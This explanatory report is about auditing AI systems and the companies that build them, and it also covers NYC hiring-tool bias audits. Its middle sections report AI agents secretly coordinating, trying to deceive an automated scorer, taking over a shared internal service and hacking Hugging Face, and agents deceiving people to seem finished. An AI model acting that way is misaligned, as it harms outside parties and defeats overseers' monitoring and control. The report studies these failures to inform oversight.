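Fish and colleagues tested the price-war explanation by rewinding the simulation and replacing an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the agent's next price by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The plans therefore affect prices, but by less than a tenth of the difference between 1.47 and 1.93, so fear of a price war is probably only part of the explanation. Retaliation was also mild. Under the instructions that produced the highest prices, when a rival changed its price, an agent moved its own in the same direction by about a tenth as much in the next period. A competitor might have profited by undercutting the agent, but these figures come from price changes that happened to occur and can't show how an agent would respond to a large cut.

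The basic result also held when different models faced each other, and with GPT-5.2, a much newer model. The market was still simple and had a fixed length. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a related finding in which firms run by language models divided several product markets between them without communicating directly.

An auditor working for one seller could examine that seller's model and instructions and find no attempt to collude. Asking the model wouldn't help, since ChatGPT assured the researchers in October 2024 that it would not lead a seller into a cartel. Detecting the harm requires comparing the market's prices with competitive prices, using either data on several sellers or a simulation like this one. The market may also have an outer loop through model training. Fish and colleagues kept their agents' queries out of the training data of later models because training could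 otherwise have become an indirect channel between competitors.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI used a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the models without some of the safeguards used in its products so that the results would show their full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

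METR, a research group that also assesses AI companies, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the activity mainly to an internal research model similar in scale to the company's GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

Faulty tasks contributed to the attack. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. METR found that agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them. Within hours they could produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat this check, which, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented.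 The attack on Hugging Face grew out of their search for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on a search for solutions to the tasks.

The group did things that a lone agent had no reason or opportunity to do. One agent became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. Others persuaded agents with little budget left to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' chance of passing but would inform the rest. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and that they wanted to help their peers. At least one agent declined because it judged the activity malicious, as a reader points out in a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*,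 the version of the report on the forum LessWrong.

METR thinks that even a single long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached some of the group's milestones. It qualifies this claim because the agents never achieved their main aim of fooling the scorer during the period it studied, and some of the coordination may have distracted them.

The size of the group alone would have made its behaviour hard to predict from individual tests. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and one of them set up the main board. If 1 agent in 10,000 would do that, an auditor who tested 100 agents separately would have a 99% chance of never seeing it. Among 30,000 agents, the chance that at least one would do it is 95%.

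### The assumed boundary and the real one

OpenAI's evaluation treated each run as a separate system. The actual system was larger in several ways.

| | What the evaluation assumed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Each worked alone | About 1,200 communicated |
| Surroundings | Controls kept agents off the open internet | Agents reached it and entered other companies' systems |
| Tasks | A capable model could solve them | No model had solved 22% of them |
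| Scorer | It measured the agents' work | Agents studied it and tried to deceive it |
| Time | The evaluation began on 7 July | Agents had used a message board in training in May |

The last difference is the incident's connection to the training loop, which an auditor who examined only the model as it stood on 7 July could not have discovered. OpenAI later reviewed its training records and found that agents had occasionally learned to communicate through improvised channels, and that training had then reinforced the habit. In one training run behind the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the habit grew out of training with an official collaboration tool, where working with other agents was useful.

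OpenAI also had warnings before the attack. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to an evaluation in which agents were using a message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, the company found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service. It took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses it had found, treating the problem as a fault in one component. The leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the importance of the communication between agents. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several signals. OpenAI first detected suspicious activity from the new round of testing on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion.

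OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. It also reports that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation. In the example above, a 100-fold reduction would cut the chance of at least one such compromise among 30,000 agents from 95% to 3%. But with 3 million agents the chance would be 95% again, and internal tests run without those instructions and software would not get the reduction.

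The outside investigation also had a boundary. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period it covered as 7 to 13 July. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the records it reviewed date from 7 July or later. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. A LessWrong commenter objected to those terms and argued for the access and editorial independence that American transport accident investigators have. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. The investigators spent six days at the company and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether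 the company's safeguards worked, so the public evidence on both points comes mainly from OpenAI.

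## Assessing the developer instead of a single model

To find out how training produced the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, an auditor would need the company's training records, its internal tools and an account of who decided what. A developer-level assessment includes all of these in the system boundary.

### Models at work before release

Developers often use a new model internally before releasing it, so an audit timed to the release comes late. In the meantime, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), a model might, for example, set up unauthorised agents inside the company or try to corrupt its successor. Apollo's business is testing models, and it wants developers to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so it has an interest in the argument. But such delays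 do happen. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had three unreleased models in early November 2026 and had finished training the first of them in July. That model could have worked inside the company for more than three months without a release to trigger an audit.

Some of the work models do in this period is AI research. Staff use the current model to write code and run experiments, the results go into the next model, and that model then does more of the work. In June 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the constraint. OpenAI's safety framework tracks a similar ability, which it calls AI self-improvement. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes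 OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released to meet the framework's "High" threshold for this ability, and notes that staff had already been using the model.

The share of code a model writes is a poor measure of who directs the research. In September 2026 Anthropic published a closer measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Work counts as led by Claude if it reaches a level Anthropic calls AL4, at which people still supervise. Anthropic reported the figure itself and used its own models as raters. An auditor would want people outside the company to rate a sample of the same work, because a generous rater could inflate the figure and a change of rater could account for part of the rise. The figure is already used in political debate. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi,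 describes how Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, included it in a list of complaints that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to publicly.

### Measuring the loop from inside

METR examined the same loop with much better access than outsiders usually get. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power, staffing and the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

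The estimate depends on which models the calculation includes.

| What the estimate covers | Pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own estimate, before the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| The same index with those models added | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Range over different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

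An auditor limited to public models would have seen less of the speed-up, and perhaps none. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speedup, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI. If the company is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it would be improving them about 1.2 times as fast without AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

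In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model gave a much larger number, estimating that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be unaided. METR treated this as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people answered with little effort and because individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the company. Bottlenecks limit the overall gain. If AI makes half the work on a project 12 times faster and doesn't speed up the other half, the project takes 1/2 + 1/24 of the old time and goes only 1.85 times as fast. So the polls and the benchmark estimate needn't conflict, though this doesn't show that either is right.

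The estimate may be too high because the index measures tasks with clear answers, which may exaggerate improvement in messier work, and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low for the coming year if Anthropic automates more of its research. METR saw no major bottleneck ahead, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work and it has little confidence in that conclusion.

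Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk that worries METR. This is a serious argument, but it makes auditing difficult because it applies most strongly to the most important findings.

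The same access led to a second, sharper finding in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The models could have done well on a test of how dangerous they were even if the company's procedure for noticing danger was late. An auditor finds that kind of fault only by comparing a company's conduct with its commitments.

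### METR's assessment of four companies

The wider precedent is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They also supplied non-public information on what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company and agreed with it which non-public facts could be published. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. It designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, independently of product releases.

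METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

To assess means, METR used benchmarks, eight open-ended challenge tasks and the companies' own accounts of how they use agents. Agents finished software projects that would take an expert days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but they did much worse at strategic judgement and stealth. To assess motive, METR drew on incidents from public documents, private disclosures and its own tests. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish, or to seem to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious steps to gain lasting power. In assessing opportunity, METR found that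 the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them highly robust. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this reassurance to weaken substantially within months. The Hugging Face attack two months later roughly fits the first half of the conclusion, although it's arguable whether those agents count as a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had launched them itself.

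METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that deep access let METR bound the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. It also calls periodic assessment of a company "much more promising" for judging misalignment than the usual assessment of one model on its release. This seems right for rogue deployments, which could start on any day, with any model then in use, and would depend on how well the company was monitoring.

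The assessment drew a wide boundary around each company but considered only a narrow range of risks. It did not look for harm to customers, so it could not have caught a problem like the flattery in GPT-4o. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-made index of the report, also lists "indirect undermining of human control" as out of scope. The definition of a rogue deployment would also miss a model that gradually shaped its successor through work that staff had asked it to do, because every agent involved would be running with permission.

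METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. That may have made it easier for them to take part, but readers won't learn which company has the weakest safeguards.

### Looking past the recorded incidents

A company's record of misbehaviour contains only what somebody noticed. Suppose its monitors flagged 40 serious incidents last month. If they catch four in five, there were about 50 incidents, and if they catch one in five, there were about 200. An outside assessor could narrow this range by independently searching a comparable set of records. If the assessor finds 30 incidents and the monitors had flagged 12 of them, the monitors catch roughly 40%, which implies about 100 incidents in all. If both searches tend to find the same blatant cases, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

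In October 2026 METR proposed an alignment assessment that would include a broad survey of misalignment at a company. OpenAI agreed to something narrower, and on 16 November it signed agreements with four outside organisations. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the agreements in detail.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
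| METR | Misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed | One run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | About six weeks; it can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

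These are still assessments of a loop rather than a finished product. Apollo's first task is to check the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers. The evidence is in the training data, the rewards and the intermediate versions, so nobody can settle the claim by questioning the final model. METR can choose its own priorities within the one run, but it had also asked to analyse internal incidents, and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example.

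OpenAI does some of this work itself. Its December post *How we measure alignment* describes how the company tracks signs of misalignment from step to step during reinforcement learning and uses them in deciding whether to continue a run. The post also reports that, contrary to what one might expect, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in production than in similar test cases. Test scores still helped to rank models, but in this case an auditor who relied on them would have overestimated how often the models misbehaved.

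Anthropic has gone further on access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic gave up the right to block what METR publishes and may ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal.

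METR's published reviews of Anthropic in October and November can't show what employee-level access will uncover, because they did not come from this arrangement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions. McCandlish says that the study of research speed was also separate from the arrangement and had begun well before it.

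### Model, system and governance

A company can also audit itself. Listed companies and banks usually have an internal audit department, whose staff report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they check. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) divided what such a department would examine at an AI developer into three levels.

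| Level | What auditors examine | What this can't tell them | Cost and disruption | How fast findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities, refusals, filters | Whether someone could steal the model's weights | High | Fast |
| System | Access controls, logging, monitoring, incident response | How often attacks on the model succeed | Medium | Moderately fast |
| Governance | Board oversight, release decisions, who can raise an alarm or stop a launch | Whether the technical controls work | Low | Slowly |

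The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but the third column contains good reasons for combining the levels. Gomez and colleagues illustrate the weakness of governance audits with the credit agency Equifax. In 2017 it had documented risk registers and incident policies, but attackers exploited known software weaknesses that it had left unpatched. OpenAI's flattering update showed the opposite pattern, because some testers sensed that something was off with the model, but OpenAI gave their unease too little weight in its release process.

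Gomez and colleagues recommend yearly audits for governance and the more stable technical controls, and more frequent ones for models and fast-changing controls, particularly after an incident or an unexpected gain in ability. After such events, they suggest a limited review that takes six to eight weeks. Yearly audits would be too slow for models, because major releases come about every 110 days, according to a figure they cite, and three or more would come out between audits. If METR is right about Anthropic, its models now also improve as much on benchmarks in one year as they used to in two.

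Their view that governance changes slowly looks less well supported. They mention that Anthropic had doubled its workforce, which can disrupt reporting lines long before the next audit. In February 2026 the company rewrote its safety policy and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. An auditor who had checked the company's conduct against the old policy in January would have had to start again in March.

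*Frontier AI Auditing*, the 2026 proposal led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), would have outside auditors check the same three levels. Its main addition is a scale of four assurance levels, which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusion. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they verify continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. AVERI recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It also proposes that auditors examine social effects such as unhealthy dependence on chatbots, which METR's assessment in May left out.

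### Legal duties on developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on the developer rather than on each model. It applies them to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each company must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it every year. The framework must cover risks from internal use, the security of model weights, and the company's use of outside assessors. The company must also send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

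The law therefore covers models that the public never sees. But the company writes the framework and makes the assessments itself, and the law does not require it to hire an independent auditor. Calvin complains that the framework Anthropic wrote to comply with the law has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is similar in this respect. Companies that sign it must make someone responsible for assurance about how they manage systemic risk and report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but they can give the job to their own staff. Six American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, went further in September 2026 by signing a White House accord that provides for external auditors. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

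### Independence, access and capacity

Outside assessors therefore work mostly by invitation, and critics doubt that they can be a check on the companies that invite them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared centre which also hosts some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to step aside from an audit.

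Money is less of a problem than in ordinary auditing, where the client pays. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access to models and free use of them. METR does need the companies' cooperation, and it has been frank about the effect. In its May assessment, it set a relatively high bar for resisting redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but a reader replied beneath the summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluator".

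The terms of that assessment also allowed selection, because any company could leave without announcement until it had approved the use of its non-public information. A company that disliked its private report could have withdrawn without the public knowing it had taken part. Four companies stayed, and METR doesn't suggest that a fifth left. But if the next round keeps this rule, its readers won't know whether any company withdrew, just as someone who sees one published Arena score doesn't know how many variants the provider tested. The simple remedy is to name the participants at the start.

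Anthropic's October terms address part of Gyges' objection from a month earlier by removing the veto on publication. Anthropic compares METR's researchers to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, but unlike a bank, Anthropic can end the arrangement, because the terms don't make it permanent.

Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collects reactions from the security industry. Jacob Krell says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, and says such small teams produce sampling error presented as assurance. But John Strand, who runs a security company, called the announcement the best news he had seen all week.

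Krell is right about rare faults but probably too pessimistic about common ones. If reviewers read 300 records chosen at random and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the records are bad, however many records there are in total. Six people can therefore test a company's claim about its usual conduct. But a sample of 300 would almost certainly miss something as rare as the agent that set up the message board. To find rare events, reviewers have to depend on automated searches or on employees who tell them where to look, which is why it matters that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them.

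OpenAI's agreements look weaker, although Sam Altman had pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-like access. According to thezvi, the assessors have no access to the company's internal chat, can speak only to certain people, and don't check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who had recently left the company, wrote that the access under negotiation in his last week was far less than Altman had promised.

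OpenAI replies that this is a first phase, that it matches access to what each evaluation needs, and that nobody has yet standardised such assessments. OpenAI is not allowed to ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These protections are useful to an assessor who already knows what to ask, but they help much less with a problem like the message board of 27 June, which on-call staff had seen and judged harmless, and which an outsider would most likely have heard about in conversation.

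Gomez and colleagues suggest that a permanent internal audit team see the most sensitive material and follow up on repairs, with outside specialists joining it for the most important reviews. If company staff did all the auditing, they would be accused of assessing their own work. A wholly external firm might not know enough to tell whether a documented control actually works, or might also be selling the company advice. The mixed arrangement would have eased the dispute over Anthropic's redactions only a little, because insiders could have confirmed that the evidence existed, but the public would still have had to trust their account of what it showed.

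## Audit boundaries set by law in hiring and on online platforms

AI developers can mostly decide whether to admit outside assessors, but the law requires some other companies to do so. New York City requires an independent audit of software that screens job applicants, and the European Union requires the largest online platforms to pay for an audit every year. These laws also set much of the system boundary in advance. If legislators draw it in the wrong place, auditors who do only what the law requires may all miss the same harm.

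### What New York City makes an auditor calculate

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law covers what it calls automated employment decision tools. An employer may not use one unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

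The calculation is set out in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). If a tool selects people, for example by passing some résumés on to an interviewer, the auditor works out a selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic category. This is the number selected divided by the number who applied. The auditor then compares each rate with the highest one:

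$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{selection rate of the category}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected category}}$$

In the department's example, a résumé tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the impact ratio for women is 0.979. The auditor repeats the calculation for combined categories, such as Hispanic women. If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the median for all applicants.

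People usually judge these ratios by the four-fifths guideline, which American federal agencies adopted in 1978. It generally treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The guideline is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination, and Local Law 144 doesn't set this or any other threshold. In another of the department's examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" places 75% of Hispanic men above the median but only 25% of Asian women, giving Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144. The department confirms in its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that the law requires no action on the results. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, but a different city body handles those claims.

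### How the required figures can mislead

The median is a poor point at which to compare scores if employers use a different cut-off. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that the required measure can't reliably detect bias because it doesn't capture differences elsewhere in the range of scores. They work for Holistic AI, a company that carries out these audits. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio at the median is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

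Missing information can matter just as much. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, studied all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 83% of them, the auditor lacked the sex or race of some applicants, and the required calculation leaves those people out. To see how much they could matter, the researchers assumed that all $x$ of them belonged to one group. If $a_{\text{app}}$ known members of that group applied and the tool selected $a_{\text{sel}}$ of them, the group's true selection rate must lie in the range

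$$\frac{a_{\text{sel}}}{a_{\text{app}}+x}\;\le\;\text{selection rate}\;\le\;\frac{a_{\text{sel}}+x}{a_{\text{app}}+x}$$

The department's résumé example has 390 Black applicants, of whom the tool selected 170, and 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. The reported impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84, but it could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27 once the 250 are counted. Those extremes are unlikely, because all 250 would have to be Black and have the same result. Under the same kind of extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could be below 0.8. The figure is 28% if people with missing data have the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, which is more plausible.

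An employer's published figures may also reflect little of its own hiring. The rule lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool, and an employer can rely on the result if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose one employer has 900 male and 900 female applicants and selects half of each, while another has 100 of each and selects 50 men and 25 women. The combined impact ratio is 0.95, and the second employer can publish it even though its own ratio is 0.5. Gerchick and colleagues think JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably all posted results from the same analyses of HireVue tools.

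If there isn't enough real data, the auditor can use test data, but the department has set no standards for it. Some auditors generated applicant scores at random, so the ratios they calculated contain no information about the tool.

The law's time limit on audits has a similar weakness. An audit expires after a year, but the law sets no limit on the age of its data. An employer could therefore renew an audit without anyone examining data from the past year. Some of the 2024 audits appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 audits they replaced.

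### Tools and employers outside the law

The law covers screening at any stage after a person applies, not just the final decision. It doesn't cover software that searches a résumé bank, contacts possible candidates or invites applications, because the people involved haven't applied for a particular job. The law would therefore not cover the advertising platform that showed Ann fewer job adverts than Ben, even though people can't apply for jobs they never hear about.

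Even for screening, the department's rule applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. The law firm Fisher Phillips points out that employers can stay outside the law by giving human managers the predominant role. If a manager's rating counts for 60% of a decision and a tool's score for 40%, nobody has to audit the tool, although its score will still determine the outcome in many close cases.

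*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone, the whole decision process that includes it, or part of that process. They also don't specify what access the auditor must have. An auditor can go beyond the minimum, and *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes audits under this law that also examined governance and risk assessment. But an employer that wants the cheapest acceptable audit has no legal reason to pay for this extra work.

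### Compliance and enforcement

Few employers have published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of nineteen in the law's first six months. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports a search of 391 employers that found audits for about 5%. The paper calls this result "null compliance" because employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. An outsider can't tell whether an employer that has published nothing is breaking the law or has concluded that the law doesn't apply.

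The published results look more reassuring when counted by impact ratio than by audit. *Null Compliance* reported 386 impact ratios from 13 audit reports, and 96% of them were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. These findings are compatible because the 13 reports averaged about 30 ratios each. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 70% of reports with 30 ratios would have at least one below 0.8.

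The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed how the department had enforced the law up to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective". The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one test caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. (Their company, DCI Consulting, also carries out these audits.)

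The department had checked the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller found at least 17 possible problems in the same set, some of which concerned the auditor's independence or the data. Researchers had already identified all 32 as having published audits, so neither check covered employers that had published none.

In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But if most complaints never reach the department, it would see little evidence even if breaches were common. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to review published audits more carefully. It declined to investigate why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding breaches that nobody had complained about.

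Enforcement may now be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a larger budget and a more aggressive commissioner, whose early priorities include algorithmic decisions. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Stricter enforcement should lead to more published audits, but it wouldn't change what the law requires auditors to calculate.

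### Three stages that each pass

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs at a large company. A résumé-screening tool chooses some of them for a recorded video interview, a second tool scores the recordings, and human interviewers choose whom to hire from those who remain.

| Stage | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio at this stage | Impact ratio since application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
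| Résumé screener | 500 of 1,000 | 450 of 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Video scorer | 200 of 500 | 162 of 450 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Human interviewers | 100 of 200 | 73 of 162 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

Each of the three stages has a ratio of 0.9, which is above four-fifths, but a woman who applies is only 73% as likely to be hired as a man who applies, because 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. For three equal stages to give an overall ratio of 0.8, each would need a ratio of about 0.93.

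The figure an auditor reports for the video scorer depends on the denominator. Under the department's rule, an auditor "may" calculate the selection rate by dividing the number who move forward by everyone who applied for the position. An auditor who does this will report 0.81. The word "may" seems to also permit dividing by the number who reached the video interview, and an auditor who does that will report 0.90. Neither figure is below 0.8, and the law doesn't require anyone to calculate the 0.73, because the last stage is entirely human.

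Separate audits of the two tools might not predict the combined ratio of 0.81. Multiplying the ratios in the table works because each one describes the people who reached that stage. If an auditor tests both tools on a general pool of applicants, they might both have a ratio of 0.9 because they reject the same women for the same reason, such as a gap in employment. Once the screener has removed those women, the video scorer would add little disparity. If the tools reject different women, the harm accumulates. To find out which is happening, the auditor has to follow the same applicants through both stages.

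Sample size also matters. With a tenth as many applicants, the company would hire about ten men and seven women, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An auditor of a small employer might need to combine several years of hiring data to get a meaningful overall ratio, and the hiring process may have changed in that time.

### A fair total with an unfair stage

An auditor who looks only at the final result can make the opposite mistake. In *Connecticut v. Teal*, decided by the US Supreme Court in 1982, Connecticut had required employees to pass a written test to become permanent supervisors. Those who failed could not be promoted, however well they did their jobs.

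| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 26 of 48 (54%) | 206 of 259 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Won promotion | 11 of 48 (23%) | 35 of 259 (14%) | 1.70 |

The test failed the four-fifths guideline, but the state then promoted a larger share of Black candidates than of white ones. Connecticut argued that this fair "bottom line" answered the complaint, but the court disagreed by five votes to four. Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that the law protects each person's opportunity to compete, so promoting 11 Black employees did nothing for those the test had excluded. The dissenters replied that this kind of claim compares groups, so the group's overall result should count.

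The 1978 federal guidelines had taken a position closer to the dissenters'. They told agencies to look first at the whole selection process, and usually to examine its parts only if the whole had an adverse impact. That procedure would catch the three-stage example but miss the test in *Teal*, while an audit limited to one tool would do the reverse. An auditor therefore has to calculate a ratio for each stage as well as for the whole process.

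Both cases rest on disparate impact, the rule that a practice can be unlawful because it excludes more of one group, even if nobody intended it to. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Congress wrote this rule into federal employment law in 1991. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. Applicants can still sue, because an executive order can't repeal a statute, but they usually have a much harder time getting a company's hiring data than a federal investigator would.

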